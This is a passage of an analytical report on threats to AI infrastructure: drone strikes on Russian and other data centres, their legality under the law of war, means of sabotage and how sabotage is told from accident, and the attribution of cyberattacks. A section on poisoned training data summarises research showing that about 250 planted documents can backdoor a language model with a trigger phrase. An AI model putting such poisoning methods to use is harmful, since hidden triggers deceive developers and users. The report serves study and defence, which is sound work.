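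According to DIESL, Russia had more to lose because it requires companies to keep data at home, and Western sanctions have also pushed them towards domestic data centres. Ukraine had moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, beyond the reach of Russian missiles. The Russian government had anticipated some of the danger. In late August, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the state take over critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it, including against drones, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. But Russia is too big for its air defences to cover, Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press.

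### How much AI capacity did Russia lose?

Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, according to the Associated Press. Mint reports that all three were at the sites Ukraine struck and that they used Nvidia A100 processors. Russia would struggle to replace even this 2020 model because of sanctions and high demand worldwide.

These reports establish where the machines were, but not whether they survived. IPinfo found that the share of Yandex Cloud addresses responding to its checks fell to about 30% of normal. Yandex's network was still publishing routes to those addresses, so the fault lay with the servers behind them. But a server stops responding whether it has burned or only lost power, so the measurement doesn't show how many were destroyed. Moreover, the measurement covers computers that Yandex rents to customers, which may not be the ones it uses to build its models.

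Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a group campaigning for internet freedom in Russia, said the attacks set the country "far behind in the AI race". According to Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, which summarises a Politico article, cyber policy researcher Oleg Shakirov said nobody really knew how great the damage was. He presumed it was considerable because two data centres were still out of action. Most of the experts in the Associated Press report expected repairs to take months, if not years.

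Shakirov's reading of the evidence is better. The lasting disruption to Yandex's voice assistant and AI chatbots shows that the company had trouble running models it had already built, but not that it lost a training run or the weights of a finished model, which are easy to copy elsewhere. Whether Russia falls behind for long depends on how many processors survived and how many more it can buy, and Yandex has disclosed little about the damage.

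CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) presented the strike on Sberbank's data centre in Balakovo as a blow to Russian AI, while the bank said its services were unaffected. Both could be right, because Mint describes the data centre as still under construction. An unfinished data centre serves few customers or none, so the bank could lose much of its future computing capacity without any disruption to its current services.

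Ukraine hit Russian AI hardware but described the strikes as retaliation. The strikes are therefore weak evidence for or against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the thesis that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them.

Within days of the strikes, people were saying that Russia's bots had fallen silent, a claim that spread much faster than any account of the supercomputers. *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (Collins, 2026) gave it a wider audience. Much of the confusion comes from the word "bot". In discussions of propaganda, it usually means a fake social media account that posts automatically. Engineers who measure web traffic use it for any program that visits websites by itself, including the crawlers that search engines use to index pages. A widely shared chart appeared to show that Russian bot traffic had dropped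 by half, but IPinfo found that the chart mostly showed Yandex's search crawler, which did less when the company's data centres were down.

Some users of X also said they were seeing fewer automated accounts promoting Russia, Donald Trump or the German party AfD. Researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted Russian disinformation campaigns, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*. Some propaganda accounts may have run on Yandex's computers and stopped posting, but the chart isn't evidence of this, and users who have just read that the bots are gone can't reliably judge whether there are fewer of them.

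### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Under the law of war, an attacker may target only fighters and military objectives. Article 52(2) of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets two conditions for a building to count as a military objective. The building must make an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, and Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* notes that the definition also binds other states as customary law. These include Iran, Israel and the United States, which never joined the protocol.

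Whether a data centre meets the first condition normally depends on how the enemy uses it or plans to use it. Just Security considers this condition fairly easy to meet. A building that processes military intelligence or runs military AI contributes to military action, while one that only stores the personnel files of park rangers does not, even if an army employs the rangers. The particular building has to serve the army, so a contract between its owner and the army is not enough. A building where developers once trained a military AI model does not meet the condition if the armed forces no longer use the building and have no plans to. The second condition requires a concrete advantage. If the army has copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one building still brings some advantage, but a smaller one.

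An attacker must establish before striking whether a building meets both conditions and, on the prevailing view, must treat it as civilian if unsure. Iran said that it attacked Amazon's data centres to find out what they did, which came close to admitting that it had not known beforehand.

Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Suppose an army rents a tenth of the servers in a building to analyse drone footage, while banks and a hospital use the rest. On the prevailing reading of the laws of war, the army's use makes the whole building a military objective. The attacker still has to take precautions and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. States disagree about which civilian harm to count. The United States and Israel leave out damage to civilian parts of a building that an attacker cannot hit separately, so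 the loss of the banks' and the hospital's servers would not count. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count that loss, and says an attacker must also consider less harmful means, such as hacking to cut off the army's access.

On either view, the attacker must count people hurt in the building or nearby, and any deaths it could foresee at the hospital when the hospital's systems failed. Inconvenience to the banks' customers does not count unless it leads to physical harm such as hunger. An attacker can rarely foresee much of this, because data centres do not usually reveal which services they host. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also raises the unsettled questions of whether data can itself be a lawful target and whether technicians who keep such a centre running might lose their civilian protection.

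Each attacker has offered some justification. Iran's Mehr News agency argues in *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش* that Iran's strikes were legitimate because the data centres supported American military operations, but nobody has published evidence that they did. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls Iran's strikes likely war crimes and says too little is known about the American and Israeli strikes on Tehran to judge them. Just Security's verdict on Iran is more conditional. It says the strikes were illegal if the enemy's forces were not using the Amazon buildings and were not about to, and that otherwise outsiders still lack the facts to weigh the civilian harm. This verdict is easier to defend, although the burden was on Iran to have good information before it fired. The Bank Sepah strike is a closer case than it looks, because paying soldiers gives an army some help, but delaying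 their salaries does not obviously give the other side a definite advantage.

Russia's defence ministry said that the Ukrainian data centres processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, according to Mehr News. If this is true, each building that did so would meet the first condition. Ukraine's strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications, but a senior official told Politico anonymously that the Ukrainians also wanted to show Russia that they could respond in kind. Retaliation does not make a civilian building a military objective. Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders’ Data Center and Airbase* reports a Ukrainian strike with a clearer justification, on a data centre that Russian forces themselves used.

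Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI thinks that the attacks on Russian data centres probably broke the law of war. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in that law, said that hosting bots or propaganda accounts would not by itself make a data centre a lawful target, so the popular story about Yandex would not have justified the strikes even if it had been true. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examined both sides' justifications. *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России* (Коледа, 2026), published by a pro-Russian outlet, reported Milanovic and Schmitt's view that Ukraine's strikes may have been unlawful because Ukraine had offered no proof that the sites had military uses. The headline accuses only Ukraine, but by the same standard Russia's statement about the Ukrainian sites needs evidence too.

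Another objection concerns attacks on a company as such, because the law requires an attacker to justify striking each building separately. Ukraine also carried out 21 strikes on the online retailer Wildberries. Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* accepts that warehouses handling drone parts could be lawful targets, but objects to justifying a whole campaign by the company's character, its tax payments and the pressure that its collapse would put on Russia. An attacker could use the same argument for striking Yandex, on which so much of Russian life depends, or the American firms on Tasnim's list.

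The side under attack also has a duty to do what it reasonably can to keep civilians and their property away from military targets. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres may determine how much danger civilians face later. South Korea built a separate data centre for its defence ministry's sensitive documents, and Amazon sells the American military self-contained units that hold no civilian data. Israel, by contrast, has argued that the big cloud companies offer its forces computing power that it could not get from state-owned data centres alone. An army that uses these companies' data centres puts its work in the same buildings as civilian bank and medical records.

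## By what means can AI development be sabotaged, and how is sabotage told from accident?

When drones hit a data centre during a war, the damage is clearly deliberate, but in peacetime investigators first have to establish whether it was. Computers often fail for ordinary reasons, and a saboteur who wants to stay hidden will imitate an ordinary failure. The table lists, in general terms, the main means of sabotage that published analyses discuss.

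| Means | Likely effect | Trace it leaves | Innocent cause it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to buildings, power or cooling | An outage of hours or many months, depending on what breaks | Debris, burn patterns, residue, camera footage | Electrical fire, storm, careless building work |
| Intrusion into control systems | Shutdown, or equipment that wears out early | Login records, leftover code, commands that no operator gave | Faulty update, operator's mistake, bad sensor |
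| Tampered hardware or software | Early failures or hidden access | The altered part or code, delivery records | Manufacturing defect, programming error |
| Poisoned training data | A model that misbehaves in certain conditions | The planted documents, if the developer kept the data | Junk on the web, quirks of training |
| Insiders | Lost work or spoiled results | Account records, changes to code, colleagues' memories | Carelessness, an ordinary bug |
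| Covert campaigns against construction | A delayed or cancelled site | Fake accounts, payments | Genuine local opposition |

### Buildings and the machines that run them

*Securing the Stack* (2026), a survey of threats by the Washington think tank American Security Project, rates "U.S. persons" as more likely than foreign states to physically attack an American data centre. It mentions protesters who used homemade explosives against data-centre equipment. It adds that owners rarely report physical intrusions because no law requires them to, so nobody knows how common such intrusions are.

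An accident can do as much damage as an attack. In September 2025 a battery caught fire in a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, during work to move the batteries. More than 600 government systems went down, and the fire destroyed a storage service that held civil servants' files and had no external backup. Police blamed careless work, although the data centre would also have been a valuable target for a hostile state.

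Industrial computers control the power, cooling and fire protection in a data centre, and an intruder who reaches them can switch equipment off from abroad. The utilities that supply the building use similar computers. According to the American Security Project, hackers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into the controls of a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023 and forced the staff to run the system by hand. They also defaced the operators' screen, which made it immediately clear that the fault was deliberate.

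A large accidental failure can look like an attack for some hours. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Many people assumed hackers were responsible. CrowdStrike could rule out an attack the same day because it knew exactly what it had sent and when. An operator without good records of who changed what would have taken much longer.

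### Tampered supplies

A saboteur can also alter equipment before the owner installs it, as Israel did with Hezbollah's pagers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists this among the threats that the industry neglects. The paper, which drew on 21 security experts, describes parts made in China as especially risky. American data centres use Chinese circuit boards, optical parts and, more recently, cooling equipment.

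That is a reason to inspect the parts, but not evidence that anyone has tampered with them. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny spying chips on server boards bound for Apple, Amazon and others. Both companies flatly denied it. If the story were true, someone should have been able to produce one of the boards, but years later nobody had done so in public.

When software is sabotaged, people outside the company can often examine the altered code. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems include. A volunteer calling himself Jia Tan had put it there after spending more than two years earning the trust of the program's maintainer. The backdoor was clearly deliberate. Many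 specialists suspected an intelligence service, because few criminals would spend that long preparing an attack, but nobody could trace the name to an identifiable person.

### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Poisoning means planting text in the training data so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the data, such as one document in a thousand. This requirement would protect the largest models, because a thousandth of their data is far more than anyone could plant.

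*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of four sizes, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They gave the bigger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each data set to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

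Whether the poisoning worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 made every model produce gibberish when given the trigger phrase, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

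The researchers got the same result with other behaviours. They taught a partly trained model of 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German at a signal. They also planted examples during fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model how to behave. These examples made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many planted ones they needed.

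These results are solid for the models tested, but they fall well short of showing that an attack on a leading AI developer would succeed. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, which is small compared with the leading models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the planted behaviour survives the safety training developers do before release, and they describe earlier research on this as inconclusive. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the effect slowly weakened. They tested only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more documents.

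The poisoned models worked normally until the trigger phrase appeared. This suits an attacker who wants a model to misbehave at a chosen moment after release, but it does not help a state that wants to delay a rival's AI project. Souly and colleagues did not try to make a model worse in general, so their figure of 250 documents does not show how much poisoned text that would take.

A developer who has kept the training data can search it for the planted documents once somebody knows what to look for, but finding out who wrote an anonymous web page is much harder. Odd behaviour alone is weak evidence of sabotage. In early 2023 two researchers, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, found that certain strings of letters made OpenAI's models evade the question, insult the user or repeat a different word. Several of the strings were Reddit usernames. These had probably entered the models' vocabulary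 but hardly ever appeared in the training text, so the models had never learned what to do with them. An investigator could have mistaken the strings for planted trigger phrases.

### Insiders

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and said he had maliciously interfered with a research team's training of an AI model. Posts on Chinese social media made the case public in October and claimed that he had disrupted more than 8,000 processors and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those claims greatly exaggerated and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. In November it sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Chinese media reported that he had been unhappy about his share of the company's computing power.

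This is the best-known case of sabotage of an AI training run, and it involved no foreign state. Nearly all the public evidence comes from ByteDance, the victim, which had an interest in making the damage look small. The loss was probably real but limited, since the company would hardly have claimed $1 million if it had lost fifty times as much and could prove it.

An insider works through an account that the employer issued, so the employer can identify him from its records far more directly than it could identify an intruder abroad. But the records don't show his motive. An intern paid by a foreign intelligence service could have made the same changes and left the same records. To tell him from an angry employee, the employer would need evidence from outside its own network, such as payments or messages.

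The employer may also prefer not to know who was responsible. IAPS reports that someone breached OpenAI's security in 2023, and that the company decided not to tell the authorities because it judged that the intruder was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. OpenAI may well have been right, but it made that judgment in private, without an intelligence agency's access to foreign communications, and the conclusion was convenient for the company.

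### Campaigns against construction

A foreign state can try to stop a data centre from being built by stirring up local opposition. Whether this counts as sabotage is debatable. Nothing is damaged, and planning officials who refuse a permit are acting lawfully, even if the campaign influenced them. The case for including it is that the state would be disrupting a rival's industry while hiding its role.

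In June 2026 OpenAI said it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how one group posed as ordinary Americans and produced comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Fake accounts posted these on X beside links to real news reports. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial governments. The other group mainly attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its members used the vocabulary of China's police, but OpenAI could not identify their organisation.

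The data-centre campaign seems to have persuaded almost nobody. OpenAI found no sign that it had spread beyond the operators' own accounts. This admission is more credible than the rest of OpenAI's report, because the company builds data centres and would benefit if people saw opponents of data centres as dupes of Beijing. Outsiders cannot check the attribution to China, because it rests largely on what the operators typed into ChatGPT.

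Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked the Justice Department to investigate known China-linked propagandists and their attempts to turn Americans against data centres, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. FDD treats his request as a second source for the allegation that China is trying to hinder American AI, but a request to investigate adds no evidence to OpenAI's.

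In 2022, though, a Chinese network used online accounts to pose as Texans worried about a rare-earths plant that the Australian company Lynas was planning in their state. China dominates the rare-earths market, and researchers who studied the network concluded that it was meant to hurt China's competitors. This precedent makes a Chinese campaign against American data centres quite believable, but whether such a campaign explains the opposition is a separate question.

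The few comic strips that Chinese operators made against data centres almost certainly did not cause the American opposition to them. The strips had hardly any readers and copied an argument that Americans had already made. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted 142 local groups in 24 American states campaigning against data centres by March 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's report. The groups had helped block or delay projects worth $64 billion. Elected officials from both parties were among the opponents, and the complaints were about electricity prices, water and noise, which residents could notice for themselves. A bigger and better campaign could matter in future. Investigators would need to look for money and fake identities to detect it, since its messages would probably be indistinguishable from what real residents write.

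### How often things fail by themselves

To judge whether a failure is suspicious, investigators need to know how often such failures happen by accident. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models gives the best-known figures for training runs. A run on 16,384 processors stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. Meta traced about 78% of the stoppages to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Engineers had automated recovery so well that the run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful work. In 2025, ByteDance's engineers reported 97% for a three-month run on 9,600 processors.

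A stoppage is therefore almost no evidence of an attack, and even a suspicious clue is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that sabotage causes one stoppage in 10,000, and that investigators find a trace, such as a login at a strange hour, that appears in 90% of sabotage cases but only 1% of innocent failures. Among 10,000 stoppages, about 100 innocent ones would show the trace, compared with 0.9 caused by sabotage, so a stoppage with the trace still has a less than 1% chance of being sabotage. If a second trace of the same quality also appears, the chance rises to about 45%, and with a third it passes 98%.

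The numbers are invented, but they show why investigators want several clues and why those clues must be independent. Three odd readings from one broken sensor count as one clue. The result also depends heavily on the starting rate of sabotage. Nobody knows that rate for AI developers, and it would be much higher for a company that a hostile government had just threatened.

A processor can return a wrong number without giving a warning or stopping the training run, a fault engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of its 419 stoppages to it. In 2023 Google's engineers wrote that they expected such errors to affect the training of their Gemini models every week or two. They looked for the errors by repeating calculations exactly and comparing the results, which works well against a single defective chip. This method would fail against malware like fast16, which spread the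 same wrong answer to every computer in the building. A developer used to chance errors may also mistake a deliberate one for an accident.

### A virus and a fire

On 3 August 2018 a computer virus began stopping machines in the Taiwanese factories of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and was an obvious target for Chinese sabotage. Production took about three days to return to normal, and the company put its loss at NT$2.6 billion, roughly $85 million. TSMC found that the virus had got in when its own staff connected a newly delivered machine to the network without scanning it first.

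The virus that stopped TSMC's factories was a variant of WannaCry, which had spread around the world the year before. The United States and Britain had attributed WannaCry to North Korea, but nobody had aimed the virus at TSMC. An investigator who only identified the malware would have wrongly accused North Korea of attacking the chip industry.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In early January 2022, during a worldwide chip shortage, a fire broke out at its Berlin plant, which makes parts for these machines. The fire burned about 200 of the site's 32,000 square metres, and within three weeks ASML told investors that it expected no significant effect on its output. In its statements that month, the company described the damage but did not give a cause.

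The fire had several features that make people think of sabotage, including a target nobody could replace and a global chip shortage at the time. These features justify a thorough investigation, but they are weak evidence of the cause, because the plant was just as valuable on every other day and the shortage lasted for many months. To call the fire sabotage, investigators would need evidence from the building, such as signs that the fire started where there was no accidental source of ignition.

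### Anchors in the Baltic

Investigators have worked hardest at telling sabotage from accident in the Baltic Sea, where ships have repeatedly broken power and data cables between countries. Fishing gear and anchors cause most of the 150 to 200 cable faults that occur worldwide each year. But since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, governments around the Baltic have had good reason to wonder whether each new break was deliberate.

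Early suspicions of sabotage often went unconfirmed. When a cable between Latvia and the Swedish island of Gotland failed in January 2025, Sweden seized the cargo ship Vezhen on suspicion of gross sabotage, but a prosecutor later ruled the breach accidental (Malay Mail, *Baltic Sea cable sabotage timeline*, 2026). Two months earlier, the Chinese ship Yi Peng 3 had been near two other cables when they broke. A Swedish inquiry found no conclusive evidence against the ship.

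The case of the tanker Eagle S went further through the courts. On Christmas Day 2024, on its way from Russia, the ship dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres and cut the Estlink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia and four telecommunications cables. The defence called it an accident, saying that the chief engineer had blamed the ship's loss of speed on an engine problem and that heavy weather had helped bring down the anchor. The Maritime Executive's *Helsinki Court Dismisses Charges in Case of Cable Damage* (2025) reports that the ship's voyage data recorder was not working and that, according to allegations in court, the ship's manager had told the captain to destroy communications. Both look suspicious, but they might also be explained by a ship that was badly run and a manager who wanted to avoid a huge bill.

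In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the criminal case against officers of the tanker Eagle S. According to the court's notice, *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025), the anchor fell because its securing mechanism failed. The judges treated this as an "incident of navigation", which under the law of the sea only the ship's flag state or the sailors' home countries may prosecute. Malay Mail wrongly gives lack of evidence as the reason for the dismissal. Prosecutors had alleged that the officers knew the anchor gear was in poor repair and neglected their duties anyway, but not that they set out to cut the cables.

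The Helsinki Court of Appeal disagreed on 27 August 2026 and sent the case back for trial. The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* reports that the court accepted that the anchor might have fallen by accident, but not that what followed was accidental. At 3.20 on the afternoon of the breaks, Finnish authorities called the ship, and the crew falsely answered that both anchors were up and secured. The ship then sailed on for more than three hours and cut the other four cables. LB.ua's *Операція проти судна Eagle S обійшлася Фінляндії майже в 14 млн євро* (2026) reports that the officers and the shipping company have asked Finland's Supreme Court for leave to appeal, so the ruling may not stand.

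The Court of Appeal's approach is useful outside shipping too, because it split one incident into stages. A fault may begin by accident but no longer be accidental once the people responsible know about it and carry on. Investigators can often learn more from what people did after the first warning than from the original failure, which may have left only a broken part as evidence.

In a later, clearer case, the cargo ship Fitburg, bound from St Petersburg to Haifa, dragged its anchor gear along about 130 kilometres of seabed on 31 December 2025 and damaged two telecommunications cables. On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced the Russian captain to three and a half years and the Azerbaijani bosun, who was in charge of work on deck, to two years and ten months. PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage* gives the court's reasons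 for finding that they acted intentionally. The crew had raised the anchor when they left St Petersburg and its securing mechanism worked, so wear could not explain why it was down again before the ship left Russian waters. The court held that both men must have known the anchor was dragging, and the bosun helped keep the ship moving for about two hours after the Finns made contact. Both deny wrongdoing, and the captain intends to appeal.

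"Intentionally" has a narrow meaning here. A court can find that a sailor knowingly damaged a cable without deciding whether he meant to weaken an opponent, which would make it sabotage. PortNews mentions no finding that the two men had that purpose or that any government had instructed them.

Intelligence services have mostly concluded that Russia did not order the cable breaks. In March 2026 Juha Martelius, the head of Finland's security police, said that as far as his service knew, the Russian state had not acted deliberately, and that other European services widely shared this view. Vedomosti overstated this in *В Финляндии признали непричастность РФ к обрывам кабелей в Балтийском море* (2026), whose headline said that Finland had recognised Russia's innocence. Lithuania's military intelligence chief called the incidents of 2023 to 2025 unintentional and said that storms had caused some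 of them, according to bb.lv's *Россия не виновата в разрыве подводного кабеля, ведущего в Латвию* (2026). His civilian counterpart agreed, but admitted that his service had not investigated the incidents and that he did not know how the investigators had reached their conclusion.

Those statements came before the Fitburg verdict, which makes it harder to call every incident of those years unintentional. They also cover only the incidents their sources had examined. *NATO Allies Foil Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Plot* (McFarlane and Slattery, 2026) reports that NATO countries caught Russian submarines near Svalbard in the spring of 2026 training with a secret weapon. If the report is right, Russia was preparing to attack cables with specialised equipment and its own navy. That is some reason to take the threat seriously, but it is not evidence about whether merchant ships drag their anchors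 on purpose, and a state with such a weapon has less need to use merchant ships.

Bad ships and bad seamanship most likely caused most of the Baltic cases, though in at least one the crew probably acted knowingly. It is still unclear why the Fitburg's crew lowered an anchor they had properly stowed, or whether anyone asked them to.

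## How is a cyberattack traced to a state?

When an anchor cuts a cable, the police can usually find the ship and question its crew. After a cyberattack, investigators may have only some connection records and a few damaged files, and the attackers may never have set foot in the victim's country. Governments still often accuse one another of cyberattacks, sometimes on very good evidence.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, set out its method in *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018). According to the guide, attribution is difficult but possible, and usually takes weeks or months. Analysts can sometimes name a likely culprit within hours, but with less certainty.

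In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, then at King's College London, disputed the common view that an attack is either traceable or not. They divided the work into three levels. On the technical level, investigators establish how the attackers got in and what they did. On the operational level, they ask what sort of attacker would have the skill, money and knowledge of the victim that the attack required. They leave the question of who was responsible, and why, to the strategic level. How hard a government tries to trace an attack depends on what it has at stake.

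### From a damaged computer to a government

Investigators first reconstruct the intrusion. They copy the affected machines before anyone repairs them, because the owner usually wants the machines running again as soon as possible and a hurried repair can destroy evidence. Then they put the surviving records in chronological order to find out how the intruders entered, which programs they used and which outside computers they contacted. Intruders often delete the records on machines they control, so copies held by somebody else, such as a telephone company, can be more useful.

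Next, analysts compare the intrusion with earlier ones. If the tools, servers and habits match, they group the intrusions into an activity cluster, a set probably carried out by the same people. They name the cluster before they know who those people are. Each security company chooses its own names, and The Hacker News (2026) lists eight for one Russian cluster, including Static Tundra, Berserk Bear and Ghost Blizzard. The names do not always cover exactly the same intrusions, because each company sees only some of the victims. A cluster is a hypothesis, since two groups that buy the same tool from the same seller can look like one.

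Investigators mostly rely on attackers' mistakes to link a cluster to the people behind it. For example, an attacker might check his private email from the server he uses for break-ins, or register a new server with a telephone number he has used before.

The evidence that connects those people to a government can be ordinary. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russians with hacking equipment in a hired car beside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. One of them had a receipt for a taxi ride to a Moscow airport from a street next to a base of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

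The American guide asks analysts to say whether they have identified the country an attack came from, the device or online identity behind it, or the person or organisation that directed it. The last is often the hardest to identify.

### How easily attackers can fake the evidence

| Evidence | What it may show | How easily an attacker can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | Which connection the traffic came through | Very easily, by renting or hacking a computer in another country |
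| Infrastructure (servers, web domains, the accounts that pay for them) | A link to earlier attacks | With some trouble, by taking over another group's servers |
| Code | A common author, or a common tool | Easily if the other group's code is public, though the finer details take skill |
| Working habits | The same people, or people with the same training | With difficulty, because the attacker has to keep up the act throughout |
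| Motive | Who stood to gain | He may not need to, since several governments often have the same motive |
| Intelligence from inside the attacker's network | Orders, reports and the people who wrote them | Only if he knows that someone is reading |

The guide puts most weight on working habits, because people find these harder to change than their tools. But a habit loses its value as evidence once somebody publishes it, because other attackers can then copy it. A government that explains its evidence to convince the public therefore also helps later attackers disguise themselves as someone else.

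A capable intelligence service can fake the evidence from infrastructure too. In October 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian hacking group, had broken into the systems of Iranian hackers and used their tools and servers to spy on victims, most of them in the Middle East. An investigator who traced one of those intrusions only to the server would have blamed Iran.

### American addresses at DeepSeek

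On 27 January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. Its chatbot had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and attackers were flooding its servers with traffic. Chinese state media, citing XLab, a research lab at the Chinese security company Qi An Xin, reported that attackers were also trying to guess passwords and that all the IP addresses used for this were in the United States.

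The addresses may well have been American, but American companies rent out a large share of the world's servers, and a customer can rent one from almost anywhere under a false name.

Addresses are even weaker evidence when the attack is a flood of traffic. In one method, which XLab had seen used against DeepSeek earlier that month, the attacker sends requests to many innocent servers and forges the return address so that the replies all go to the victim. The victim's records then list the innocent servers. Attackers can also use a botnet, a large collection of cameras, routers and other devices that have been hacked without their owners noticing. XLab reported that two botnets, HailBot and RapperBot, joined the attack on 30 January, and took this as a sign that professionals who attack for money were involved.

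In August 2025 American prosecutors charged a 22-year-old man from Oregon with running RapperBot and renting it to customers. If the charge is right, an American probably supplied some of the traffic that hit DeepSeek, but his nationality is no evidence of who paid for it. Nobody has publicly shown that a government did, and extortionists and vandals attack popular websites in the same way.

### Forged code at the Winter Olympics

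Code can resemble the work of groups from several countries, though it looks like better evidence than an address because somebody had to write it. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a destructive program that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disabled the organisers' wireless network and website. Within days, different companies had found resemblances to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

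Olympic Destroyer seemed to resemble North Korean malware most closely. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program of the tool versions used to build it. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the record in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in a program by Lazarus, a group of North Korean hackers. Few people know about this record, so it seemed unlikely that anyone had forged it.

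Then the researchers compared the record with the rest of the program. According to the record, the author had used tools from the late 1990s, but the program referred to components that Microsoft introduced years later. Someone had copied the record from the North Korean program into this one. Kaspersky published its finding in March 2018.

Michael Matonis, an analyst at the American company FireEye, got further by setting the destructive code aside. According to a 2019 account by Andy Greenberg of Wired, Matonis began with an infected document that the attackers had used to get in. He found similar documents and traced the servers connected with them to a web domain that the FBI had already listed in its warnings about break-ins at American election offices in 2016. American prosecutors blamed those break-ins on the GRU. In October 2020 they also charged six officers of GRU Unit 74455,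 which analysts call Sandworm, over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer. Russia denied any involvement.

An analyst who relied on motive could have accused either Russia or North Korea. The International Olympic Committee had barred Russia's team from competing under the Russian flag because of doping, and North Korea has been hostile to the host country for more than seventy years.

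The forgers got a detail wrong that few people would ever check, which is encouraging for investigators. But it is weak evidence that false flags usually fail, because researchers can only study the ones they have detected. An attack with a perfect forgery would still be attributed to someone else.

### Inside North Korea's network

On 24 November 2014, employees of Sony Pictures saw a red skeleton on their screens, with threats from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. The attackers wiped thousands of computers and published private emails and unreleased films. Later they demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un.

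On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government. Its published reasons were that the malware resembled earlier North Korean programs and contained internet addresses that North Korean hackers had used before. Many independent experts were unconvinced, with good reason on that evidence. Others could have obtained the older code, and some of the addresses belonged to hacked computers that anyone might have used. The attackers' first messages also had not mentioned the film. Some sceptics thought a dismissed employee was a more likely culprit.

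The FBI's director, James Comey, added in January 2015 that the attackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real IP addresses, which only North Koreans used. Eleven days later, David Sanger and Martin Fackler reported in the New York Times that the National Security Agency had had access to North Korean networks since 2010, and that what it found there had persuaded President Obama that North Korea was responsible. As with Stuxnet, the public learned of the decisive evidence from reporters' sources, most of them anonymous.

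Outsiders cannot check that account, but it explains why the government was much more certain than its published evidence justified. Publishing the rest would have shown the North Koreans which of their computers the Americans were reading. The access had not prevented the attack, because the first deceptive emails to Sony's staff looked much like any others.

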